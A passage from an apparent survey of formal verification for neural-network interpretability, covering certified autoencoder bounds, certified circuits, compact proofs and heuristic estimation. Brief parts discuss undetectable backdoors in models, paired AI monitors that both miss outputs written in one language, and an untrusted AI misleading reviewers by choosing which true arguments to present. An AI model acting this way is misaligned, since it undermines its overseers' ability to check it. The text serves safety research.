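Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 with an extra penalty on the size of the error over the whole box made the certified bound about 90% tighter. It also reduced the number of active features on the original sentences from 74 to 14, which makes an explanation shorter, but it somewhat increased the error on those sentences.

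The improvement is real, but the bounds were very loose to begin with. After retraining, the median bound was still about 50, while the median box extended only 0.69 from its centre in its widest direction. A replacement that might be wrong by 50 gives an auditor little help in working out what a change of 0.69 does to the model. The true gap may be much smaller than the bound, but nobody has proved that. In very small boxes, extending 0.01 in every direction, retraining worsened the median bound from 11 to 30. Retraining traded accuracy close to the original sentence for better behaviour further away.

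The verifier can also prove that particular features stay in the top 20. In a smaller case with four features, A and B are the top two on the original sentence. Over the box, A's activity lies between 5 and 7, B's between 3 and 6, C's between 2 and 4, and D's between 0 and 1. Only B can reach A's minimum of 5, so A always stays in the top two. Both A and C can reach B's minimum of 3, so B might drop out, and the verifier certifies only A.

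With this method, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features that they survive, even after retraining. They attribute this to the model's own sensitivity to paraphrase. That is plausible given the 21% figure, but the bounds are too loose to settle it. The autoencoder for Llama 3.2 1B keeps the 32 most active of its 131,072 features. Under full rephrasing, the verifier could not determine for about 131,000 of them whether they would be among those 32.

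Each of these proofs covers only one layer at a time. To cover a whole model, the verifier would have to show that everything one block can output lies inside the box it has checked for the next block. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small for that. So no proof yet shows that the explanation holds for a set of sentences all the way through the model.

### Circuits that hold over a region

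A circuit is made of the network's own components, so it avoids the errors of a replacement model, but the rest of the network may still matter on inputs that nobody sampled. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search for circuits that provably agree with the network over a region of inputs.

A circuit is called *input-robust* if its output stays within a chosen tolerance of the network's output for every input near a given set of pictures. To prove this, one can make a copy of the network in which everything outside the circuit has a fixed value, and join it to the original so that both receive the same picture. An ordinary verifier can then bound the difference between the two outputs, as if it were checking one larger network.

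They also deal with the choice of values for the patched components. Setting a component to zero is arbitrary, since it may never be zero in normal use, and an average is only one of many possible values. A circuit is *patching-robust* if it gives nearly the right answer for any values of the other components that some input in a stated region produces. To prove this, the circuit half of the joined network gets the picture to be explained, and the full network gets any picture from the region. The components outside the circuit take their values from the full network.

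The search is a simple one that removes components in turn. The usual version leaves a component out if the output hardly changes on the samples, while the certified version does so only if the verifier proves that the output hardly changes anywhere in the region. Hadad and colleagues compared the two on four sets of pictures, with 100 circuits for each. The table shows their results for input robustness.

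| Pictures | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Average size, sampled and certified | Average time for the certified search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet, runway views | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

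The certified circuits always hold, because the search removes a component only when it can prove that doing so is safe. On average, they had only about one to three more components than the circuits found from samples, which were wrong somewhere in the region more than half the time, and nine times out of ten for runway views. For patching, the circuits found with zeros or averages held in 33% to 63% of cases.

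The certified search took thousands of times as long as sampling, which needed less than a second. It also depends on the verifiers, so it works for the small vision networks in the verification competition but not for a large language model. Where it does work, the extra time seems clearly worthwhile for anyone who plans to rely on the circuit.

### Several exact circuits for one function

More than one circuit can agree with the network on every possible input. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six components. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so two equal values give 0.

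v₁ = x₂

v₂ = v₃ = x₁

v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂

v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The network outputs v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ v₃ ⊕ v₄ ⊕ v₅ ⊕ v₆. Here v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ is always 0, so the output is x₂.

Researchers generally prefer small circuits, and Hadad and colleagues use the example to distinguish four meanings of "small". The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} is *quasi-minimal* because it contains at least one component, v₁, whose removal breaks it. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is *locally minimal* because removing any single component breaks it, although v₂ and v₃ could be removed together. The circuit {v₂, v₄} is *subset-minimal* because it computes x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂ and no smaller part of it does. The circuit {v₁} is *cardinally minimal* because no working circuit has fewer components.

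Of the 64 possible selections from the six components, 16 reproduce the function exactly, and five of those are subset-minimal. These minimal circuits support different explanations. Someone who finds {v₁} will report that the network copies its second input, while someone who finds {v₂, v₄} will report that it computes whether the inputs differ and then uses the first input to recover the second. Both can prove their circuit correct on all four possible inputs, so a certificate of faithfulness does not single out one explanation.

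Each circuit is exact in isolation, so a reviewer who believes in either one can predict the network's output. But either belief can lead to a wrong prediction when somebody changes the network. A reviewer who believes in {v₁} expects that deleting v₂ will have no effect, but the output becomes x₁ ⊕ x₂, because nothing cancels v₃ any more. A reviewer who believes in {v₂, v₄} expects that deleting v₁ will have no effect, but the output becomes 0 for every input.

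Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, since {v₁} is the smallest and still leads to the wrong prediction about v₂. A stricter patching test helps by letting each component outside the circuit take its value from a different input. Then v₂ and v₃ no longer have to be equal, so a circuit that leaves out either of them can fail, as can one that leaves out v₁, v₄ or v₅. The only minimal circuit that passes is {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}. It is larger, but it leads to a more accurate account, in which one component copies x₂ and two pairs cancel.

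Hadad and colleagues prove that, in tests of this strict kind, adding components to a working circuit never breaks it if the removed components can take any such mixture of values and the region for patching includes the region for inputs. The simple search then always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. If these conditions don't hold, the search can get stuck, as it would at {v₁, v₂, v₃}.

Under the same condition, they can also look for the smallest working circuit. They collect small groups of components such that every working circuit must include at least one member of each group. The smallest set with a member of every group can't be larger than the smallest working circuit. In some runs, the simple search had already found a working circuit of that size, which proves that no smaller one exists.

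More than one answer can pass even the strict test. If a network outputs the larger of two units' values, and both are 1 for a given picture, then either unit alone guarantees an output of 1, whatever value between 0 and 1 the other takes.

The same ambiguity affects explanations that describe an algorithm. Researchers often test these by copying internal values from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. For example, a network might have three hidden units that hold the positive numbers a, b and c, and an output that adds them. To test the claim that the network adds a and b first and then c, someone can replace the first two units' values with those from another run, and the output changes exactly as predicted. The equivalent test for the claim that it adds b and c first also succeeds, but the network adds all three at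 once. Several algorithms can pass such tests perfectly on the same network, and one algorithm can fit several parts of a network equally well.

One response is to give up on a unique explanation and accept any that lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable if reviewers specify which predictions and changes they need. For the XOR network, predicting the output and predicting what happens when v₂ fails require different circuits.

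### How hard it is to find a circuit

Searching for the best circuit can also take a great deal of computation. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses many versions of the problem for multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks like Bollig's. Finding a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the network on a single input is already NP-hard, so it is at least as hard as verifying ReLU networks. It remains hard for shallow networks, and for many versions of the problem an approximate answer is also hard to find. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every input can be harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit requires reasoning about all the inputs.

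Adolfi and colleagues did find useful problems that are easy, including the search for a quasi-minimal circuit. The search takes the neurons in some order and assumes that the network works with none of them removed and fails with all of them removed. It removes the first half, then tries removing more if the network still works or fewer if it fails. Halving the range each time leads to a point where removing one more neuron breaks the circuit. For a million neurons this takes about 20 checks, while repeating the simple search until every remaining neuron is essential could take half a trillion.

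The 20 checks establish much less. They produce a circuit that works and one neuron it needs, but any number of its other neurons could be superfluous. Someone who deletes the known neuron and sees the behaviour vanish may think they have found the mechanism, when they have found one part of it among many other components. Adolfi and colleagues suggest this helps explain why circuits in experiments sometimes look faithful but turn out not to be.

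These results, like the NP-completeness of verification, are about the worst case, but Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental record suggests that real networks are at least as hard. Inspection is also limited when the supplier is dishonest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that a supplier can hide behaviours that no one can find efficiently without a secret key.

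A verifier can certify that a circuit agrees with a network without anyone having to look for hidden behaviour first. If the circuit leaves out the part of the network that treats one unusual input differently, a sound verifier can't certify it over any region where that part changes the output by more than the tolerance. But the failure to certify doesn't identify the input responsible unless the verifier also finds a counterexample, and a certificate for a region that excludes that input gives no protection against the hidden behaviour.

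### Feature labels are not part of the proof

Certifying an explanation proves that it agrees with the network over a stated region. For a circuit, this means that its output stays close to the network's output there, and for an autoencoder it means that it reproduces the numbers in one layer to within δ. Neither result guarantees that people interpret the features correctly. If somebody shuffled the labels on the GPT-2 autoencoder, "mould growth" might end up on a feature that responds to football scores. Every bound that Ladner and Althoff certified would still be correct, because the proofs do not use the labels.

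The usual evidence for the labels is weak. Developers have a language model write each label and then score how well the label predicts when the feature is active. Ladner and Althoff cite work by Thomas Heap and colleagues, who found that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights get scores similar to those trained on real models. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a good score can't show that the labels describe something the model learned. They also cite Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features. Two auditors could therefore examine one model with two equally accurate autoencoders and get different lists of features.

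A feature can also be missing. If the autoencoder has no feature for growing pathogens, an auditor will never see one activate, however small δ is. Ladner and Althoff suggest that an error that stays large despite retraining is a sign of too few features. Checking for this would catch some missing features, but probably not one whose absence adds little to the total error.

So an auditor who wants to block requests about pathogens has to test the label separately. She can collect text that wasn't used to write the label, and check whether the feature responds to requests about growing pathogens but not to sentences about workplace culture. This tests only a sample, so it has the same weakness that samples had in Bollig's network. To replace the test with a proof, someone would have to define mathematically which sentences are about growing a pathogen, which is as hard as defining which pictures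 show a dog.

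## Explanations that make proofs shorter

People can also test an explanation of a network by using it in a proof. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove things about it with less computation than someone who doesn't. For the network that adds fifty maxima, knowing how it was organised reduced the number of cases in a proof from a billion to a hundred. This test doesn't rely on feature labels or on a reviewer's feeling that they understand the network.

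Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried using explanations of how a model works to shorten proofs about it. They studied small transformers that find the largest of four numbers, and looked for *compact proofs*, which take far less computation than trying every input. These proofs give a lower bound on a particular trained model's accuracy over all inputs, whereas a certified circuit agrees with its network near some chosen inputs.

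### A program that computes a bound

Each proof has two parts. One is a program C that takes a model's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that for every model M′ of the same architecture,

C(M′) ≤ accuracy of M′.

People write the argument once. Running C on the trained weights then gives a bound b, and the record of that run completes the proof. The argument is short compared with the list of weights, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs.

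An explanation of the model helps people choose a good C, but the inequality has to hold even if the explanation is wrong. In that case, C returns a number that is low but still satisfies the inequality.

At one extreme, C can ignore the weights and return 0, which is a valid but uninformative bound that requires no computation. At the other, C can run the model on every input and return its exact accuracy. The useful proofs lie in between. Gross and colleagues ran C in ordinary computer arithmetic and left the rounding errors to future work, so their proofs have the same gap that Murray exploited.

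### How the model finds the largest number

The input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences. Gross and colleagues trained 151 models from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the total. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all sequences.

A model gives each of the 64 possible answers a score and outputs the one with the highest score. Most of each score comes from a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of contributions from the four input numbers. The last number in the sequence also makes a small direct contribution to the score.

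The head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to, so each number's contribution favours that number as the answer. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about e^1.236, or 3.44, almost regardless of the last number. In the sequence 50, 47, 20, 3, the number 47 gets about a fortieth of the weight of 50, so the output is almost entirely the contribution of 50. If 49 replaces 47, it gets 29% of the weight of 50, and the details of its contribution start to matter. Copying is unreliable for the numbers from 0 to about 6, but only one sequence in 7,000 contains only those numbers.

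The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the attention to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

### From 16.8 million sequences to 179,000 cases

The structure of the attention head lets a proof skip most sequences. Take the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30 and some wrong answer, such as 20. Leaving the small effects of position aside, the model prefers 50 to this wrong answer exactly when

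T(10) + T(20) + T(50) + T(30) < 0,

where T(t) is the number t's unnormalised weight multiplied by how far its contribution, together with the direct one, favours the wrong answer over 50. Suppose the model is right on 10, 10, 50, 30 and also on 20, 20, 50, 30. Then

2T(10) + T(50) + T(30) < 0 and 2T(20) + T(50) + T(30) < 0.

Adding these and halving the result gives the inequality for the original sequence, so nobody has to check it separately. The same argument works for every wrong answer.

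A proof therefore has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other that may be repeated. Suppose the largest is 50, the last is 30, and two of the remaining three places hold smaller numbers. There are 50 candidates for the repeated number. If 48 of them pass, the proof covers every way of filling the two places from those 48. Since the 50 can be in any of the three places, 50 checks cover 3 × 48² = 6,912 sequences. The proof assumes the least favourable order, which weakens the result only slightly because position matters little.

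There are about 179,000 cases in total. Each is also quick to check, because C first computes tables of attention scores and contributions and then only looks values up. The number of operations falls from 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) to 2²⁵ (34 million). Gross and colleagues call this the *cubic* proof because the work grows with the cube of how many different numbers can occur. It certifies an average accuracy of 95.31%.

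### Treating all the small numbers together

To get below cubic growth, a proof must avoid going through every combination of largest, last and other number, and the mechanism helps it do so. In one model that Gross and colleagues examined closely, copying the largest number usually gave the right answer a lead of at least 7 points, while the contribution of another number could typically favour a wrong answer by about 43. If that other number is only 1 smaller than the largest, its lower weight reduces the 43 to about 13, which is still enough to change the answer. The 43 falls to about 1.1 if the number is 3 smaller, and to 0.3 if it is 4 smaller.

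When all the other numbers are well below the largest, a crude check is enough. The proof combines the highest weight any of these other numbers could get with the most harmful contribution any of them could make, even if the two belong to different numbers. It counts a sequence as a failure if the second-largest number is too close to the largest, although the model usually gets such sequences right. In the model studied, about 6.9% of sequences are counted as failures for this reason.

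The required distance is usually between 1 and 5. The most obvious search for it takes longer than the brute-force proof, but C only has to store the distances and check that they work. As with a Lean proof, the search doesn't lengthen what has to be checked.

### The "mean+diff" step

The sub-cubic proof loses much more accuracy when it separately bounds quantities that depend on each other. Suppose it needs the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), where x, y and z can each take 64 values. Trying every combination takes 262,144 steps. Minimising f and g separately takes only 8,192, but the two minima may occur at different values of y, while a real input has only one.

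For example, let y be 1 or 2. When y is 1, f is −1 or 1, depending on x, and g is 3. When y is 2, f is 9 or 11, and g is −7. So f + g is always 2 or 4. But the smallest f is −1 and the smallest g is −7, so adding the separate minima gives a lower bound of −8.

The repair is to move the part of f that depends on y into the other term. Let h(y) be the average of f over x, here 0 or 10. Then

f(x, y) + g(y, z) = [h(y) + g(y, z)] + [f(x, y) − h(y)],

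and the sum is at least the minimum of the first bracket plus the minimum of the second. The first bracket is always 3 and the second is at least −1, so the bound is 2, which is exact. In general, the bound is off by at most twice the largest difference between f and h. It is therefore good when f hardly depends on x, and somebody has to know which variable that is. In these transformers, the direct contribution depends mainly on the answer under consideration and very little on the last number.

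The table shows that the step doubles the certified accuracy and adds almost no work. The last column gives the unexplained dimensionality, which measures how much the proof leaves unexplained. All figures are averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Certified accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
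| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, attention reduced to its main pattern | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| The same, with a faster but cruder error bound | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

The cubic bound is far below the models' true accuracy. A typical model gets about 13,000 sequences wrong, but the proof leaves 787,000 uncertified. The proof identifies which groups of sequences it has certified, so someone deploying the model could restrict it to those groups.

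### Measuring what a proof leaves unexplained

*Unexplained dimensionality* is the number of values that a proof must calculate from the model because no explanation supplies them. The brute-force proof treats the model as a table with 64 scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof needs only three tables of 64 × 64 values and two of 64 × 4, or 12,800 values (close to 2¹⁴).

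Across 102 ways of writing the proof, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive. Part of it is unavoidable, because a program with fewer values to compute usually performs fewer operations.

A proof has to treat whatever it leaves out as harmful as possible, which Gross and colleagues call *pessimal ablation*. The proof gives the omitted components the values that make the model do worst, rather than setting them to zero or to an average as a circuit test might, so a good result can't come from a lucky choice of values.

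A more faithful explanation gives a better bound at the same proof length. One group of proofs assumes that the table of attention scores has a single main pattern, in which each entry is roughly one value for the last number multiplied by another for the number the head attends to. On average this pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next one, but the ratio varied between models. For one type of proof, the fitted line gives a bound of 54% of the true accuracy at a ratio of 500, and 59% at a ratio of 750. The ratio accounted for only about two fifths of the variation in the bound between models.

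The trend is the opposite across different types of proof, where those that use more of the explanation have worse bounds. Each simplification discards a small part of what the model does, and the proof then has to use a worst-case bound for that part.

### Longer sequences and other tasks

Compact proofs save more computation as the number of possible inputs grows. Gross and colleagues also trained models to find the largest of 20 numbers, for which brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The cubic proof certified 88.4% accuracy on average in under two minutes.

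These models have no ReLU units, which make up a large part of most networks. In 2024 Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied small transformers that have ReLU units and add numbers the way a clock adds hours. They found that each unit computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, so together the units approximate an integral. This let them bound what the units do without trying every input.

In the same year, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and others studied group operations, the task for which Chughtai's and Stander's teams had given contradictory explanations. Neither explanation was enough to prove a useful bound. Wu and Jaburi's team worked out a more complete one and used it to certify at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on a group of 120 elements. Their proof took a third as long as brute force, which is a small saving, but trying to write a proof exposed gaps in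 both earlier explanations.

It is much less clear whether the method can work for large models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote in 2025 that nobody knew how to scale compact proofs to much larger models and still get informative bounds. Gross and colleagues think the answer depends partly on whether interpretability itself will scale, but they also found an obstacle that a better explanation might not remove.

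### Small errors that add up in the worst way

Suppose a calculation has a hundred errors, each either +0.1 or −0.1. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. Someone who knows nothing about the signs can prove only that the total is at most 10.

Networks multiply errors as well as adding them, which makes this worse. The attention table in these transformers is the product of four matrices. The shortest proofs avoid multiplying them out by separating the main patterns of each matrix from a remainder that looks like noise, then bounding the effect of the remainders. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the remainders change the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85, but the proofs' bounds on this change are much larger. The actual error is harmless, because raising a number by 1 adds about 7 to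 its score.

| Method | Limit on the error |
|---|---|
| Multiply the remainders out and compare the entries | 1.85 |
| Multiply them out, then use the most the product can stretch a vector | 10.7 |
| Multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Bound the differences row by row, one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 |

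The third method shows the problem. The four matrices can stretch a vector by factors of up to about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30. Their product stretches vectors by at most 7.6, because the direction that one matrix stretches most isn't the one the next matrix stretches most. But a proof that doesn't multiply the matrices has to allow for the directions lining up.

With an error limit of 97, the proof can establish only that the largest number gets more attention than numbers that are at least 14 smaller. About 40% of sequences satisfy that condition, and proofs of this kind certified 32% of sequences on average. With a limit of 2,732, the other numbers would have to be about 390 smaller, but the numbers only go up to 63, so the proof establishes nothing.

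This model has one layer. If the bound for each layer were four times too large and the next layer multiplied the excess, ten layers would make it about a million times too large. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation that people could understand of why the errors in a particular network don't build up. If so, better interpretability won't be enough, because there is no such explanation to find. They suggest giving up the worst-case guarantee and arguing about the typical case.

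### Estimates that people can revise

Such an argument can give a much closer estimate than a proof does, but the estimate can be too low, which a proved upper bound cannot be. Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four remainders with random numbers from the same distribution a hundred times, and the largest difference averaged 1.31. The true value is 1.85, and the proved bound is 43.

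In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) of the Alignment Research Center try to make this kind of reasoning precise. Their basic rule is that if nobody knows how two quantities X and Y are related, the default estimate for the average of XY is the average of X times the average of Y. Anyone can overturn the estimate by pointing out a relation.

Suppose two monitoring programs check an AI's output, and each misses 1% of dangerous outputs. From these figures alone, we can prove only that between 0 and 1% of dangerous outputs get past both programs. The default estimate, which treats the misses as independent, is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. Then somebody shows that both programs miss everything written in a particular language, which makes up 0.5% of dangerous outputs. On the rest, each program misses about 0.5%, and treating those misses as independent adds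 only 0.0025%. The new estimate is 0.5025%, about fifty times the old one.

Mathematicians already reason this way about prime numbers. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if the two events are treated as independent, x and x + 2 are both prime with probability about 1/(ln N)². This predicts infinitely many such pairs, which most mathematicians believe but nobody has proved. Accounting for known relations between the two events raises the expected number of pairs by about 30%. But the same reasoning predicts infinitely many prime pairs x and x + 1, which is false because one of the two is always even. Someone who hadn't noticed this would have given the false statement a probability of 1, because the calculation allows for chance but not for relations that nobody has spotted.

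Christiano and colleagues want a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. It must always return a number, whereas a proof checker can return "unknown". They list properties a good estimator should have. For instance, its estimates should be consistent with any proofs it is given, and repeating or reordering the arguments shouldn't change the result. They knew of no estimator with all of these properties.

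The problem is already hard for small logic circuits. In one example from Christiano and colleagues, a circuit takes three random input bits and outputs 1 when exactly one of two AND gates outputs 1. If every gate is treated as independent, each AND gate has a 3/8 chance of outputting 1, and the circuit has a 30/64 chance, or about 47%. The true probability is 25%, because the two gates share an input. Christiano and colleagues also have a version of the method that accepts advice about which relations to track, but it often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

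A valid argument can make even a good estimator's estimate less accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and the task is to estimate their sum. The default estimate is 0, and a proof that A is 1 raises it to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error has grown from 1 to 2. This will sometimes happen by chance, but somebody who chooses the arguments can make it happen on purpose. An untrusted AI could make its design look safe by choosing which true arguments to give reviewers. Reviewers who have a formal proof don't have to worry about what the AI left out, because no further argument can overturn a correct proof.

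### Beating random sampling on random networks

The Alignment Research Center's main recent result appears in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The method uses a network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs, without running the network on any of them.

The two-unit network that computes |x₁ − x₂| shows the idea. If the inputs are independent and standard normal, their difference is normal with variance 2. The average of ReLU over that distribution is √2/√(2π), or about 0.564, so the two units together average 1.128. In a deeper network, a layer's outputs are no longer exactly normal, so the algorithm tracks their *cumulants*. The first cumulants are the averages, the second describe how values vary together, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution is from normal. The algorithm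 drops cumulants above a chosen order, which are presumed to add little. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes this as a form of an algorithm from the 2022 paper, with new details that were essential for its accuracy.

The algorithm beat random sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 ReLU units each, over a wide range of amounts of computation and sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Wu and colleagues also prove that, for a network of width n, the algorithm reaches a given small error with about n times less computation than sampling. The proof assumes polynomial units instead of ReLU and a fixed number of layers, and the algorithm scales less well with depth than sampling does.

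The result matters most for rare events. If a failure has probability p, the squared error of an estimate from N samples averages about p/N, while always guessing 0 has a squared error of p². So sampling beats guessing 0 only when N is greater than 1/p, which is a million samples for a one-in-a-million failure. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* uses a similar argument to show why a small squared error doesn't mean that a method has detected a rare event. Wu and colleagues found that their methods' advantage over sampling grew as the events became rarer, as a safety application would need.

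However, these networks are untrained and have random weights. Presuming independence should work unusually well on them, because their weights are independent. Training creates relations between weights, and a dangerous behaviour might depend on one that nobody has noticed. Sampling has the advantage that its error shrinks in a known way with more samples for any network, whereas the proved result for the new method is an average over random networks and guarantees nothing about one trained model. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, the Center's executive director, describes its plan to explain networks and use the explanations to detect misalignment as "an ambitious bet", which seems fair.

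### Short proofs that explain nothing

Gross and colleagues conclude that compact proofs both require and provide understanding. This can't be true of every short proof, since a program that always returns 0 as its lower bound on a model's performance gives a short proof without any understanding of the model. Comparing only proofs with equally good bounds excludes this case.

The paper's cubic proof is a harder case. It certifies 95% accuracy with four million times fewer operations than brute force, but it never uses the fact that the model attends to larger numbers or that it copies them. Its averaging argument holds for any transformer with this architecture, whatever the model has learned. Someone could follow every step and still not know how the model finds the largest number. The proof is short because people understand the general principle behind attention's design, not because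 they understand this model's mechanism.

Even the shorter proofs use only part of the explanation. Some reduce the attention table to its main pattern, but they don't rely on the fact that the pattern rises steadily with the size of the number. Gross and colleagues remark that an automatic search for compact proofs therefore couldn't be expected to discover this fact, although it is the first thing a person would want to know.

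People can also understand something without having a short proof of it. Anyone who has studied probability understands why random errors mostly cancel, but that understanding doesn't prove that the errors in a particular product of matrices mostly cancel.

For a given bound, the length of a proof indicates how much regularity in the model the proof exploits, but not whether a person understands that regularity. The Alignment Research Center accepts this distinction. Its *Competing with sampling* contrasts the partial, human understanding that most interpretability research aims for with the Center's own goal of "full, algorithmic understanding", in which an algorithm takes the explanation as input and computes an estimate from it. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, suggests that the ability to match random sampling could serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.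 By that definition, researchers could fully interpret a model that no person understands.

A reviewer who relies on an explanation should therefore check whether the proof depends on the part she cares about, by removing that part and computing the bound again. Without the "mean+diff" step, the certified accuracy fell from 70% to 35%, so the bound depended heavily on the fact behind that step, that some quantities barely vary. If the bound stays the same when she removes the claim that the model attends to larger numbers, the proof is no evidence for that claim.

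## Specifications and models of the world

The transformers in the compact proofs take four whole numbers and have to pick the largest, so a proof can cover every possible input, and nobody disputes what the right answer is. For a design that acts in the world, people have to decide what counts as safe and describe the surroundings it will act in. Mistakes in either task have caused trouble even in systems much simpler than today's AI.

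### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe it, since the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. In fact the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's signals. In *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) saw no reason to think that a proof that the program was correct would have prevented the false alarm.

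Suppose a simplified radar sends 25 pulses a second, and its program works out an object's distance from the time since the latest pulse. In the 0.04 seconds between pulses, radio waves can reach an object 6,000 kilometres away and return. A valid proof shows that the program gives the right distance for every object within that range. But an echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds, and by then the radar has sent more than sixty further pulses. The program times the echo from the latest one and reports an object less than 6,000 kilometres away. The proof doesn't cover this error because the environment model contains only nearby objects.

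An engineer who understood the mechanism might have noticed the problem. Once she knows that the program matches each echo to the latest pulse, she can ask what might return an echo after the next pulse has gone out. Someone who reads only the theorem would have to notice the condition "within 6,000 kilometres" and wonder what lies beyond that distance.

Smith distinguished a program's relationship to a model of the world from that model's relationship to the world itself. Proofs concern the first, and he thought nobody had a theory of the second. Simulations don't test the second either, because they run on a model too. He wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", since a proof shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree.

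His examples show how hard it is to write the specification. A program that has to split a number into two factors can answer 1 × 14 for 14. If the specification then forbids the factor 1, the program can answer −1 × −14. The specification for the sorting routine that returned an empty list had the same kind of gap. A specification can also be too strict. If a contract requires a refrigerator to stay between 3 and 6 degrees, a good refrigerator violates it when the owner puts a running toaster inside. To exclude that case, the contract has to describe how people will use the refrigerator.

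### Fetzer and his critics

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification*, a 1988 article. He argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which cause physical machines to act. He wrote that a general and completely reliable way to guarantee what a program will do was "not even a theoretical possibility".

Ten researchers responded in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), that called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denied that their field promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that two of the field's leading figures, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, had promised one.

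Much of the argument concerned Hoare's statement that people can in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. The logician Jon Barwise (1989) quoted it in his review of the dispute, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, and a reader pointed out that he had left out Hoare's qualification that the program is executed "in any given environment". Barwise restored the words but noted that they are ambiguous. Fetzer's objection applies if they mean the physical surroundings, whereas Hoare's claim is defensible if they mean a mathematical description of the surroundings. In that case, a proof is useful only to the extent that the description is accurate.

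Taken literally, Fetzer's claim of impossibility is false, as Ladkin (2019) shows in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is a logical truth, such as "the light is on or it is not", every program on every machine meets it. The refutation works only because this specification places no requirement on the machine. If the specification required the light to be on, the proof would have to assume a working bulb.

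Other critics thought the assumptions about hardware were harmless. W. R. Bevier, M. K. Smith and W. D. Young argued that the gap between a physical logic gate and the function it computes is too small to matter. Barwise largely agreed about computers, but thought their users and surroundings were far harder to model. A good model of a user might need to include what she believes about the program, what she wants, and how well she uses a mouse.

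Experience supports Barwise on both points. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) asked a colleague, Gerwin Klein, what people still test in seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof of all its functions. They test code that the proof assumes is correct and configurations it doesn't cover. They also test whether the interface is what its authors intended, how fast the kernel runs, and how it works with other software. Paulson says the evidence suggests that people don't find bugs in the verified code itself. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, had signed the letter against Fetzer. She later wrote, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

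By then, little of the dispute over logic remained. Fetzer (1990) held that proofs provide relative and inconclusive evidence about a program's performance, not a guarantee of it. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether.

### Guaranteed safe AI

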